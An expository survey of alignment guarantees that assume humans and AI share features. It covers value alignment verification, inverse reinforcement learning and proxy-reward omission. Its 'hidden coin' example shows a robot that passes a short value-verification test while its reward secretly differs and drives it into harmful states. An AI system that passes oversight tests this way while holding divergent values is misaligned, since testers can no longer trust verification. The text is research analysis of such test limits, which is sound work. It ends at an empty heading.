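# Alignment guarantees that depend on a shared set of features

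## What it means for a guarantee to depend on features

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want. Much of its evidence comes from testing how systems behave on particular tasks. A smaller part of the field works with guarantees, which are mathematical proofs that a system has a certain property, for example that any robot that passes a short test will act well in a given environment. Many of these proofs assume that the person and the machine describe the world in the same terms, or in terms that translate into each other. This assumption has to be tested empirically, since the proofs don't establish it.

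### The basic terms

*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a robot that carries a mug of coffee for someone. A *state* is the whole situation at one moment, including where the robot's arm is, how full the mug is and what else is on the table. A *policy* is the rule by which the robot picks an action in each state, such as "when the mug is full, move slowly". A *reward* is a number that scores a state, say 10 for a mug that has reached its owner and −50 for coffee on a laptop. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is two steps away counts as 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 now. The best policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

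People judge a state by a few *features*, which are numerical properties such as the tilt of a mug in degrees or its distance from a laptop in centimetres. If φ(s) is the list of features of state s, a *linear reward* is a weighted sum of them, R(s) = w·φ(s). With weights of −1 per degree of tilt and 0.5 per centimetre of distance, a mug tilted by 10 degrees and 40 centimetres from the laptop scores −10 + 20 = 10. Linearity alone restricts the reward very little, because the features can be as complicated as one likes, and the list could even contain only the reward itself. Assuming that both parties have the list is a much stronger requirement.

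An agent's *ontology* is the set of features or concepts it uses to describe the world. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, define it as a function that takes a course of events and returns how strongly each feature on a person's list is present. These strengths describe the events as they are, whether or not the person can work them out. For example, the list may include whether a proof is correct, even if the proof is too long for the person to check. Ontologies differ even between people. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, recall that young children think a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching the same amount go into both. Because the child lacks the adult's concept of volume, the two may find it hard to agree on a fair share.

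A neural network's *representation* of an input is the list of activations that encodes the input inside the network. Nobody chose these numbers. A phone that groups photographs by face, for example, compares lists of this kind. A *concept* is a property that people can name, such as "has wheels", and that researchers use some method to look for in the representation. Many such methods start from the *linear representation hypothesis*, the claim that models encode concepts as directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + …, where h(x) is the representation of input x, each ρ is the strength of one concept in x, and each w is that concept's direction.

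Researchers look for concepts in a model by starting either with human labels or with the model's own representations. To train a *probe*, for example, someone labels a thousand photographs of mugs as full or empty, runs them through the model, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the representation. A *sparse autoencoder*, which starts with the representations, is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each representation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Its training penalises both the error of the rewritten version and the total size of the weights, and the second penalty drives most weights to zero. People then look at the inputs on which a direction is active and give it a name.

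In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million directions on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 directions were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). One was active on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, though the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues call these directions "features", but showing that a direction is a feature in the sense above, a property that the model itself uses, takes separate evidence. They also warn that their collection is incomplete. The weighted sums left up to 35 percent of the variance in the representations unexplained.

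### The conditional form

The results share the form "if human and model share features φ, then property P holds". *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) proves that an efficient test can determine whether a rational robot's values match a person's, provided the robot "shares linear reward features with the human". *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) notes that methods for learning good behaviour from an expert typically rely on the learner knowing the features that determine the true reward. For image classifiers, *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) defines what it means to satisfy a specification only relative to a chosen map from concept names to numbers.

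A proof of this kind can be valid even when its premise is false. Suppose an engineer correctly calculates that a lift can hold eight people, and nine get in. The lift may still hold, but the calculation is no longer a reason to think it will. Similarly, a model whose features differ from ours may still have property P for some other reason, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

The proof and the premise also need different kinds of checking. A computer can verify the proof line by line. The premise is about a person and a machine, and the person's side is hard to examine because their features are in their head. Lang and Forré's theory begins by assuming a list of the human's features, but they concede that nobody has an explicit specification of that list.

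Bobu and colleagues show where robot learning from people assumes shared features. They write φ_H for the human's features and φ_R for the robot's. The person acts on φ_H, but the robot interprets the demonstration as evidence about a reward over φ_R. If φ_H cannot be recovered from φ_R, the robot may learn the wrong reward and then pursue it competently. After reviewing more than 100 papers on robot learning, they conclude that it is unreasonable to expect the two sets of features to match automatically.

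### Four degrees of agreement

"Sharing" features can mean several things, and a proof may hold under one meaning but not another. A street with a bike lane illustrates the differences. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) use a similar case in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* to show how an observer misreads someone who does not know that the lane is there. Suppose a cyclist and a motorist describe the same streets. The cyclist records the width in metres of the part for cars, c, and of the bike lane, b, and rates each street by R = 3b − c. A street with 7 metres for cars and 3 for bicycles scores 9 − 7 = 2.

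The features are identical when the motorist and the cyclist note the same two numbers, even if they name them differently. The cyclist's weights then mean the same thing to both of them, and a theorem that assumes shared features applies without modification.

**Features related by a linear map.** Now the motorist has no concept of a bike lane. He notes the total width of the street, t, and the width for cars, c. These determine the width of the bike lane, because b = t − c. This formula is a *translation map*, a function that turns one agent's features into another's. Substituting it into the cyclist's rating gives R = 3t − 4c, and the street from before still scores 30 − 28 = 2. The rating is still a weighted sum, so results about linear rewards carry over, but the weights can change. The weight on c is −1 for the cyclist and −4 for the motorist, though they agree about every street. Anyone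 who compared their weights without translating first would wrongly conclude that they disagree.

Bobu and colleagues count features as easy to recover if a linear map can recover them, because a more complicated map could need a great many human labels to fit.

**Features related by a non-linear map that loses no information.** This time the motorist notes the total width t and the share of it that belongs to cars, q = c/t. Again no information is lost, since c = tq and b = t(1 − q). But the rating becomes R = t(3 − 4q), which no weighted sum of t and q can reproduce. When q falls from 1 to 0.5, the rating rises by 20 on a street 10 metres wide and by 12 on a street 6 metres wide. In a weighted sum, the same change in q would add the same amount on every street. A learner that considers only linear rewards over the motorist's features will therefore never find the cyclist's rating, however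 many streets it sees. This is called *misspecification*, which means that the truth lies outside the set of hypotheses the learner considers.

Shi and colleagues give an example of the same gap inside a network. Two features share a single number h = f₁ − f₂, and each is independently on (1) with a small probability p and otherwise off (0). A decoder that treats a positive h as "the first is on" and a negative h as "the second is on" is wrong only when both are on. Its R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.95 for p = 0.05. The best linear decoder scores 0.5 however small p is. A poor result from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent.

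Keeping all the information is also not enough for a human reader. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) ask when a person can safely give a number inside a machine the name of one of their own concepts. Rescaling the number is harmless, as is any other change that keeps larger values larger. But if the values are shuffled arbitrarily, a person watching the number can't tell what a rise in it means, even if the shuffle is reversible in principle. Marconato and colleagues therefore require each machine concept to depend on a single human one and, on average, to move steadily in one direction as the human one grows.

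**Features for which no map exists.** Finally, suppose the motorist records only the total width, t. A street with 7 metres for cars and 3 for bicycles then looks the same to him as one with 10 metres for cars and no bike lane, but the cyclist scores them 2 and −10. No function of t can give both scores, because t is 10 for both streets. A larger network or more measurements of total width would not help; he has to measure something new. Haug and colleagues model such a learner by a matrix A, its "worldview", which acts on the true features. Here A = (1 1), which adds the two widths. The two streets differ by (−3, 3), which A sends to zero, and the learner cannot detect any difference that A sends to zero. The same problem arises with the two features that Shi and colleagues compress into one number, h. Since h is 0 both when the two features are on and when they are off, no decoder can distinguish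 the two cases.

Lacking a concept and lacking information are therefore separate problems. The motorist who notes t and c has never heard of bike lanes, but loses no information as a result.

Real cases fall between these four. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) treats agreement as a spectrum, where the consequences of an imperfect match depend on properties of the map, such as whether it preserves order. A map can also hold in some places but not others. Suppose every bike lane in the motorist's town takes up a fifth of the street. Then b = 0.2t, and the motorist who notes only the total width appears to have a perfect linear translation. It fails in any town where bike lanes take up a different share of the street. This is why Bobu and colleagues ask for a map that works in every state, though no finite sample of states can show that one exists.

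### Why the assumption is easy to miss

In the reward functions R(s) = w·φ(s) for the human and R′(s) = w′·φ(s) for the robot, the repeated φ is the only sign of the assumption that they share features.

A specification written in words also depends on the system having the concepts those words refer to. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) discusses Isaac Asimov's First Law, the rule from his fiction that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. An AI system can be given that rule only if it has the concepts of injury and harm. A label that reads "harm" doesn't prove that it does, since a label can match a concept in all the familiar cases and differ from it in others. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues cite a classifier that had learned to identify wolves by the snow in the background of their pictures. They also cite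 the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian, and attribute the death to the car having no concept of someone crossing the street away from a crosswalk. A written requirement that the car yield to pedestrians would have looked complete even though the car lacked that concept.

A model's feature for "honest" can also differ from what a person means by the word. A person may mean that a speaker says what the speaker believes. If the training labels came from raters who could check only whether an answer was true, the model's feature includes lies that happen to be true and excludes sincere mistakes.

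More examples reduce the problem but don't remove it. Rane and colleagues cite the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" and point towards a rabbit. The word might mean the rabbit, a stage in the rabbit's life, or the rabbit's undetached parts, and Quine argued that all of these fit whatever evidence the linguist collects. A more ordinary version arises when a person corrects a robot. If the correction makes no sense in terms of the robot's features, that is a sign that something is missing from them. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022) describes a worse case, in which the person was reacting to something outside the robot's features but those features explain the correction anyway. The same thing happens to the motorist whose local bike lanes always take up a fifth of the street. He would explain the cyclist's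 ratings by the street's total width, and every rating in town would fit that explanation.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people who study networks want to find human concepts there and are quick to think they have. They expect that even the concepts humans and machines seem to share would differ on close inspection, though they assume this and do not measure it. Their example is a single unit in a language model that tracked the sentiment of text fairly well, which its discoverers at OpenAI named the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather write sentiment_M, with M for machine, so that nobody assumes it matches the human concept.

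## Testing a reward function written in shared features

Few people could write down a reward function for driving, because they would have to decide how many metres of following distance are worth one lane change, and weigh everything else they care about on the road in the same way. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) proposes that a robot watch an expert instead. It assumes that the expert is trying to maximise a linear reward R(s) = w·φ(s), and that the robot knows the features φ but not the weights w. Under these assumptions, the robot can do almost as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own reward, without learning w.

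### Copying an expert's feature totals

The method compares policies by their feature totals. To get them, run a policy π, record every feature at every step, discount later steps by γ and add everything up. The average over many runs is a list μ(π) with one number per feature. Since each step earns w·φ(s), the value of the policy is w·μ(π). Now suppose that the robot has found a policy whose totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's totals, μ_E. Then:

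V(expert) − V(π) = w·μ_E − w·μ(π) = w·(μ_E − μ(π))

|w·(μ_E − μ(π))| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖ ≤ ‖w‖ε

‖w‖ is the length of the list w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With weights (0.6, −0.4), expert totals (4.0, 1.0) and robot totals (3.9, 1.1), the expert's policy is worth 2.00 and the robot's is worth 1.90. The bound allows a difference of up to 0.721 × 0.141, or about 0.102.

The first equality holds only if the expert and the robot use the same features φ, because the weights are the expert's and the totals are the robot's measurements. Suppose the expert also cares, with weight u, about a property z that is missing from φ. The true difference in value then has an extra term, u times the difference in the discounted totals of z. The robot never measures z, and nothing in the method keeps this term small.

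To find a matching policy, the robot starts from an arbitrary one. It looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats until the margin is at most ε. Finally, it mixes the collected policies, choosing one at random before each run, so that the average totals come close to the expert's. The number of demonstrations that suffices depends on the number of features k, not on the number of states. In one experiment, Abbeel and Ng used a grid of 16,384 cells with 64 features, and a few demonstrations brought the robot close to the expert's performance.

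They also tried the method in a highway simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" one that meant hitting as many cars as possible, and the learned policies reproduced every style. The features recorded the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. All five styles were about lanes and collisions, so the experiment could not test what happens when a feature is missing. With these features, a driver who also kept clear of motorcycles would have looked like someone who changes lanes a lot.

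*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models reward learning as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. In the paper's example, they make paperclips and staples, and θ sets the value of a paperclip relative to a staple. The shared features are the numbers of paperclips and staples, so if the person also cared about wasting wire, no value of θ could express that.

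In that game, the robot shares the person's reward by definition and only has to learn θ. A robot that someone else built or trained has its own reward R′, and its user has to find out whether R′ is acceptable.

### What the test has to establish

Brown and colleagues propose a short set of questions that a person can ask any robot, which they compare to a driving test. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) still cites their work as the formal account of how to check an agent's values with few queries.

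They call a policy π′ *ε-value aligned* in an environment if, from every state s,

V*(s) − V^π′(s) ≤ ε.

Both values use the human's reward R. V*(s) is the most reward any policy could get from s onwards, and V^π′(s) is what the robot's policy gets. When ε = 0, the alignment is exact, and no policy does better than the robot's under R.

The robot in the main theorem is rational, so it always takes an action that is best under its reward function R′. Every policy that is optimal under R′ must also be optimal under the human's reward function R. The *aligned reward set* of R consists of all the R′ that meet this condition. R′ need not equal R, since doubling every reward changes no decision. A reward function that gives every state zero is outside the set, because every policy is optimal under it, including those the human dislikes.

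With linear rewards, the tester can check membership of this set by arithmetic. Let a be a best action in state s under the human's reward, and let b be a worse one. Let Φ(s, a) be the feature totals from taking a in s and following the human's best policy afterwards, and Φ(s, b) the totals from starting with b instead. Because a is better, the human's weights w satisfy w·(Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0. The tester requires the robot's weights w′ to satisfy the same inequality, w′·(Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0. The weights that do so lie on one side of a plane through zero, a region called a *half-space*. The tester writes one such difference for every state and every pair of a best and a worse action, stacks them as the rows of a matrix Δ, and checks that every entry of Δw′ is positive.

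The reason this works is easiest to see when each state has a single best action. If Δw′ > 0, then departing from the human's best policy for one step always lowers the robot's return under its own reward function. This makes the human's policy the only optimal one under that reward function, so the robot will follow it. The tester can drop the many rows of Δ that repeat or follow from others.

### How many questions it takes

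Brown and colleagues illustrate the test on a small island. The human gives 50 to the green goal cell, −1 to each white land cell and −50 to each blue water cell. The three features indicate a cell's colour, so w = (50, −1, −50). Two preference questions are enough to verify a robot here. One checks that it would rather reach the goal than visit more land, and the other that it would rather cross land than water.

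Their Theorem 1 gives four settings in which exact verification is possible for rational robots with shared linear features. The settings differ in what the tester can ask. In the table, V(s) is the total reward the robot expects from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the total it expects if it starts with action a. The number of linearly independent feature lists among the states is r, which is at most k, and d is the largest number of states one action can lead to. The island figures assume moves always succeed, so d = 1.

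| What the tester asks for | How the tester uses the answers | Questions | On the island |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights w′ | Computes Δw′ | 1 | 1 |
| The reward R′(s) in chosen states | Solves w′·φ(s) = R′(s) for w′, then computes Δw′ | r | 3 |
| The values V and Q | Recovers R′(s) as Q(s, a) minus γ times the average V of the next state, then solves for w′ | Up to r(1 + d) | 6 |
| Preferences between two courses of events | Reads each answer as an inequality on w′ | One per remaining row of Δ, if a suitable pair exists | 2 |

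The settings need different degrees of agreement about features. The motorist described earlier notes a street's total width t and its width for cars c, with weights (3, −4), and he agrees with the cyclist about every street. If a tester asks for his weights and reads them as weights on the cyclist's features, b and c, the tester will think he ranks a street with 5 metres for cars and 1 for bicycles above a street with 7 for cars and 3 for bicycles. Both he and the cyclist rank them the other way round. If the tester asks him to score two streets instead and solves for the weights on b and c, the result is (3, −1), which matches the cyclist's weights, so the motorist passes.

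So when the tester asks about rewards, values or preferences, the robot's reward only has to equal some weighted sum of the human's features in every state. The robot doesn't have to use those features internally. This premise is weaker than the theorem's wording suggests, but the questions in the table do not check whether the robot satisfies it.

Brown and colleagues also ran tests with simulated cars. Positions and speeds vary continuously there, so Δ can't have a row for every state, and they used preferences between pairs of trajectories as questions instead. One of these tests has only six questions. In a pilot with preferences from real people, accuracy was 72 percent. People answer inconsistently, and they may also care about things that the simulator's features leave out, but an accuracy figure can't separate these two sources of error.

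### A robot that passes with a hidden feature

Now put a coin under one of the island's blue cells. The robot adds 60 for the coin, and the tester has no feature for coins:

R′(s) = 50·green(s) − 1·white(s) − 50·blue(s) + 60·coin(s)

The tester asks for the rewards of the goal, one white cell and one blue cell without a coin. The answers are 50, −1 and −50. Solving for three weights gives w′ = (50, −1, −50), which equals the human's w, so Δw′ > 0 and the robot passes. But the robot gives the cell with the coin a reward of −50 + 60 = +10, while the human gives it −50. The two preference questions don't reveal this difference either, as long as none of their paths crosses that cell.

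The damage can be much larger than 60. Suppose a run ends at the goal, the robot can stay on a cell indefinitely, and γ = 0.9. Staying with the coin is then worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100 by the robot's reward, twice as much as the goal. From a neighbouring cell, the robot will walk into the water and stay there, which is worth −500 by the human's reward.

The tester's calculation could not have revealed the problem, because three independent equations in three unknowns always have a solution. Only a fourth answer could contradict the other three. If the island has 40 blue cells, one extra question about a randomly chosen blue cell has a 1 in 40 chance of finding the coin, and the tester would have to ask about all 40 to rule it out. The test is short because the tester assumes that cells with the same features have the same reward. Without that assumption, the tester could learn nothing about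 one cell from the answer for another.

Asking for the weights themselves would have worked better here, because a tester who expected three numbers and received four would see that the robot uses a different set of features. But this works only if the robot's reward is stored as a list of feature weights, and a reward computed by a large neural network has no such list.

The coin also shows that testing a robot has a different requirement from teaching one. For the test, the human's features must account for everything in the robot's reward. Bobu and colleagues, who were concerned with teaching, score a robot's representation by how well a linear map can recover the human's features from it. The island robot meets that requirement perfectly, because the map only has to ignore the coin. Their score also penalizes each dimension of the robot's representation, to discourage irrelevant features,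 and the coin would affect only that penalty.

### Can the assumption be defended?

Brown and colleagues say that shared linear features are their biggest assumption. One good defence of linearity is that the features can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the state, and that a network can learn them from raw data. In *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, Panigrahi and Patnaik reimplemented the tests and extended them to gridworlds with a non-linear mapping from features to reward, and they still report high accuracy and few false verdicts. But a non-linear function of a cell's colour still depends only on colour, so it can't represent a coin.

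Abbeel and Ng point out that with a separate feature for every state and action, a linear reward can express any reward function. The tester would then be sure not to have left out the coin, but r would grow with the number of states. If every cell of their 16,384-cell grid had its own feature, a tester would have to ask for 16,384 rewards, while 64 are enough with the coarser features.

Features learned from data may also differ from the human's. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used more than 52,000 simulated preferences to train reward networks whose inputs included all the information needed to infer the true reward. On three tasks (reaching for a target, feeding a patient and scratching an itch), the learned rewards ranked 97, 98 and 93 percent of unseen pairs correctly. Robots trained on them succeeded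 in 10, 60 and 1 percent of runs, compared with 83, 99 and 97 percent for robots trained on the true reward.

For example, in most of the feeding robot's training runs, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller *signed* difference between spoon and mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. In front of the face, both shrink as the spoon nears the mouth. But behind the head the signed difference is negative, so the network scored moving the spoon there higher than feeding the patient.

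Another defence relies on methods that let robots notice and learn features they lack. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), the robot estimates how well any of its hypotheses explains what a person does. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a person teaches the robot a missing feature by guiding it from states where the feature is strong to states where the feature is weak. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) notes that earlier methods of this kind needed hand-defined features or simple states such as positions, and instead uses preferences to align a robot's visual representation.

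These methods help when the person has a feature that the robot lacks, but the island robot has all of its tester's features and one more. It can explain everything the tester does, so it has no reason to suspect that their features differ. The tester can't teach it the extra feature, because only the robot has it.

Extra features do hurt performance in practice. For the reaching task, Tien and colleagues gave the reward network joint angles and angular velocities, which have no bearing on the true reward. The robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Its performance improved almost linearly as they removed these features.

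Roughly correct features may also be enough if the error they leave is small in every state. Abbeel and Ng note that if the true reward is w·φ plus a remainder, the loss grows at most in proportion to the remainder's largest size. But the coin's remainder is 60 in one state and zero in all the others, so a tester who samples ordinary cells will miss it.

Rough agreement on typical cases is a poor guide because the robot leaves those cases to look for states where its learned reward is high, including states where that reward is too high. Tien and colleagues found that optimising a wrongly learned reward drove the robot away from the situations in the training data, towards ones with high predicted reward but low true reward. A short test can easily miss such an error. In their experiments, the itch-scratching robot almost never scratches the itch, yet its reward gives the correct answer to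 92.8 percent of preference questions. If a tester drew six questions at random from the same kind of data, it would get all six right with a probability of 0.928⁶, or about 64 percent. Brown and colleagues choose their questions more cleverly, but they use φ to do so.

### Testing without linear features

Their Theorem 2 doesn't require linear features. It covers all environments that share a given set of states, and the number of questions stays constant however many environments there are. But the human and the robot must share that set of states, and the tester must be able to build any test environment, choosing which actions exist and where each one leads. Each answer is also much longer than before, because it is the robot's whole policy in an environment.

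A sketch using the island shows how so few questions can be enough. The tester makes the goal and one blue cell into traps that the robot can't leave. Under the human's reward, these are one of the best cells, worth 50, and one of the worst, worth −50. On every other cell, the robot can either stay forever or accept a lottery that moves it to the goal with probability p and to the blue trap otherwise. A white cell is worth −1, which is 49 percent of the way from −50 to 50, so the human would be indifferent between the two options at p = 0.49. The tester sets p for white cells to 0.50 in one environment and 0.48 in another. A robot with the human's values accepts the lottery in the first and refuses it in the second. Each other kind of cell gets its own pair of probabilities in the same two environments, so two policies place the relative score of every cell within a narrow range.

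This test detects the problem with the robot in the coin example. On an ordinary blue cell, even a 1 percent chance of the goal is better than staying, because staying is as bad as losing the lottery. On the coin's cell, the robot refuses the same lottery because it values staying at 10 per step and the lottery at only −49. The tester learns that something is wrong with that cell without needing a concept of a coin.

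But this depends on the tester's list including the coin's cell as a separate state. If the list contained only "goal", "land" and "water", the tester would place the robot on some water cell, watch it accept the lottery and test no other water cells. Sharing a state space therefore demands less than sharing features, since the tester has to tell the cells apart but doesn't have to know what makes them different. It is still a strong demand for a robot in a kitchen, because two situations that look the same to the tester may differ in something that changes the robot's reward.

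Building arbitrary environments is even harder. Testers can't offer a self-driving car on a real motorway a lottery between reaching its destination and crashing. They can do this in a simulator, but then the test covers only what the simulator represents, which its designers chose using their own features.

*Alignment via Generalization* drops the idea of a single true reward. It examines whether a model that satisfies a sample of requirements will also satisfy new ones from the same population, but not whether that population captures what people want. If nobody who writes requirements has thought of coins under the water, the sample will contain no requirement about them.

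## What a missing feature costs and how a learner can notice it

The island robot had one more feature than its tester. A designer can also leave something that people care about out of a reward. The harm depends on what a robot can gain by sacrificing the missing property.

### Trading away what the reward leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by L numbers called attributes. For a system that recommends videos, the attributes might be advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. People's utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a continuous function C, which also rises with every attribute, must not exceed zero. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designer gives the robot a *proxy*, a utility function that depends on only J of the L attributes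 (J < L). The robot moves the world through feasible states to make the proxy as high as possible.

An example with two attributes shows the danger. Let a be revenue and w well-being, both measured from today's level, with a + w ≤ 0 as the resource limit and U = −2^(−a) − 2^(−w). Each unit of well-being lost doubles the harm, while each unit of revenue gained is worth half as much as the one before. The world starts at a = w = 0, where U = −2. If the proxy mentions only revenue, the robot raises a by lowering w until w reaches its floor. U ends at about −1,024 if the floor is −10, and at about −1.05 million if it is −20.

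Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 gives exact conditions under which this happens with every incomplete proxy. For every level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact, which here means bounded, so no attribute can go to plus or minus infinity while utility stays above u. If this holds, then for every u and every omitted attribute, a low enough floor on that attribute ensures that optimising the proxy drives utility to u or below. The proxy can be any continuous function that increases with the attributes it includes. The loss is limited for any fixed floor, and is "arbitrarily large" only in the sense that a lower floor allows a larger loss.

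The proof starts from s*, the state with the highest proxy score among feasible states with utility of at least u. Such a state exists because a continuous function reaches a maximum on a compact set. Lowering an unmentioned attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on a mentioned one gives a state with a higher proxy score than s*, because the proxy leaves out the attribute that fell. The new state is feasible if the floor is low enough to allow the trade. The highest proxy score therefore belongs to a state with utility below u, and a robot that keeps raising its score has to let utility fall below u. In the example, no state with U ≥ −1,024 has revenue of 10 or more, but a floor of −11 lets the robot reach a revenue of 11, where U is about −2,048.

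The converse also holds. If the sets aren't compact, there is some incomplete proxy that isn't guaranteed to lead to disaster. Suppose U = 2a + w, with the same resource limit. Gaining a unit of revenue then always adds twice as much utility as the lost well-being takes away, and a robot that maximises revenue alone makes people better off forever. So leaving out an attribute is ruinous only if the trade eventually does more harm than good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell interpret this as diminishing returns, and they prove that the sets are compact if the value of each attribute, per unit of resources, shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows (plus some technical conditions). The value of most things people want seems to diminish this way.

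The video recommender example shows a milder loss. Utility is the sum of four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose all four start at 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.07 of each and zero of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. Negative values also count toward the limit because they are squared, so the system gains nothing by pushing diversity below zero.

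They prove that two changes to the set-up help. One is to make the robot hold every unmentioned attribute constant. Utility then changes only through the mentioned attributes, and with a suitable proxy, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. In the two-attribute example, this robot would do nothing, because revenue can't rise unless well-being falls. The harder problem is that the robot can't hold an attribute constant unless it can detect changes in it, so it still needs the feature that is missing from the reward.

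The other change is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals. This isn't enough alone, because a malicious or clumsy robot could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the first check. Against the worst such robot, the best plan is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which wastes nothing and lowers an unmentioned attribute only when that lets it raise a mentioned one. The person names the J attributes that are currently worth most per unit of resources. Close to the current state, anything that raises this proxy also raises utility. At a = 3 and w = −3, for example, a little more well-being is worth 64 times as much as the same amount of revenue, so the person should tell the robot to raise well-being and check again before the balance shifts. With both changes, the robot converges to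 the best feasible state.

All of this assumes that the person knows, at each check, which attributes matter most. The model suits a designer who values too many things to write down, but not one who has no concept of what is going wrong.

### A person who plans with simpler concepts

The person may also have fewer concepts than the learner. In an example from Rane and colleagues, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she could reach through an unlocked building, but she doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows all the routes concludes that she prefers the restaurant.

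The observer is doing *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means inferring a reward from behaviour. The standard method looks for P(R | ζ), the probability of a reward R given an observed path ζ, and it calculates how likely each path is as if the person had planned with the true dynamics T, the rule for what each action leads to. Rane and colleagues replace T with T̃, the dynamics as the person understands them, and infer both unknowns together:

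P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

They call this *inverse construal*. They tested it in small mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal, where three-by-three blocks of squares stand for buildings. Some squares in the blocks are lighter blue "notches" that people can walk through. A simulated walker who hasn't noticed the notches treats every block as solid. In the hardest scenario, the walker prefers pink but overlooks the notches, and can reach pink without them in only one of three mazes. The walker therefore ends at pink once and at yellow twice.

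A made-up example shows how the two methods can lead to different conclusions. Suppose that a walker who can see a way to both goals picks the less preferred one a tenth of the time. If the observer assumes that the walker knows about notches, the three paths have a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 if yellow is the favourite and 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 if pink is. With equal prior odds, the observer is 90 percent sure of yellow. The second method also considers that the walker may not know about notches. A walker who doesn't know about them would take the last two paths with probability 1, because yellow would seem the only reachable goal. The three paths would then have a probability of 0.9 if pink is the favourite and 0.1 if yellow is. Adding these to the earlier figures, again with equal prior odds, gives pink a probability of 0.909 / 1.09, or 83 percent.

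The actual results had the same pattern. The learner that modelled only rewards confidently but wrongly concluded that the walker preferred yellow. The learner that modelled both inferred the preference correctly. When the walker knew about the notches, it did about as well as the simpler learner.

Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker had realised that notches were passable and which goal the walker preferred. In the three easier scenarios, 98 or 99 percent named the right goal, compared with 70 percent in the hardest one. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with those of the joint learner and at 0.76 with those of the reward-only learner, although each correlation is based on only four scenarios. The instructions had told participants that walkers might overlook the notches and that a goal might then seem out of reach. So the study is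 good evidence that people can use an alternative concept once someone has suggested it, but weak evidence that they would think of it themselves. The joint learner had the same help, since its designers had built in the two ways of seeing the maze. Rane and colleagues say that a hard-coded list like this would not be enough in the real world.

They also borrow a bound on the damage. It compares how well two policies do on the true task: one learned with the person's construal taken into account, and one learned without it. The difference in value is at most

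γ × |R|max / (1 − γ)² × m

where |R|max is the largest reward in absolute size. The mismatch m adds up the differences between the true and the construed probabilities of what happens next, for the action where that sum is largest. With γ = 0.9, a maximum reward of 1 and m = 0.1, the bound is 0.9 / 0.01 × 0.1 = 9. No return can exceed 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 in size. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound therefore allows almost total failure. (If they can also be negative, returns run from −10 to 10, and 9 is a little under half the range.)

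A mismatch of 0.1 is small. It arises if the person thinks an action succeeds 90 percent of the time when the true figure is 95 percent. The mismatch would have to be about 0.011 to bring the bound down to 1. In the maze, the walker is certain that a notch is a wall when it is certainly open, so m is 2 and the bound is 180, which rules out nothing. A large upper bound doesn't show that failure will occur, only that there is little guarantee against it when the observer has misjudged what the person knows.

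### How small errors about the person become large errors about the reward

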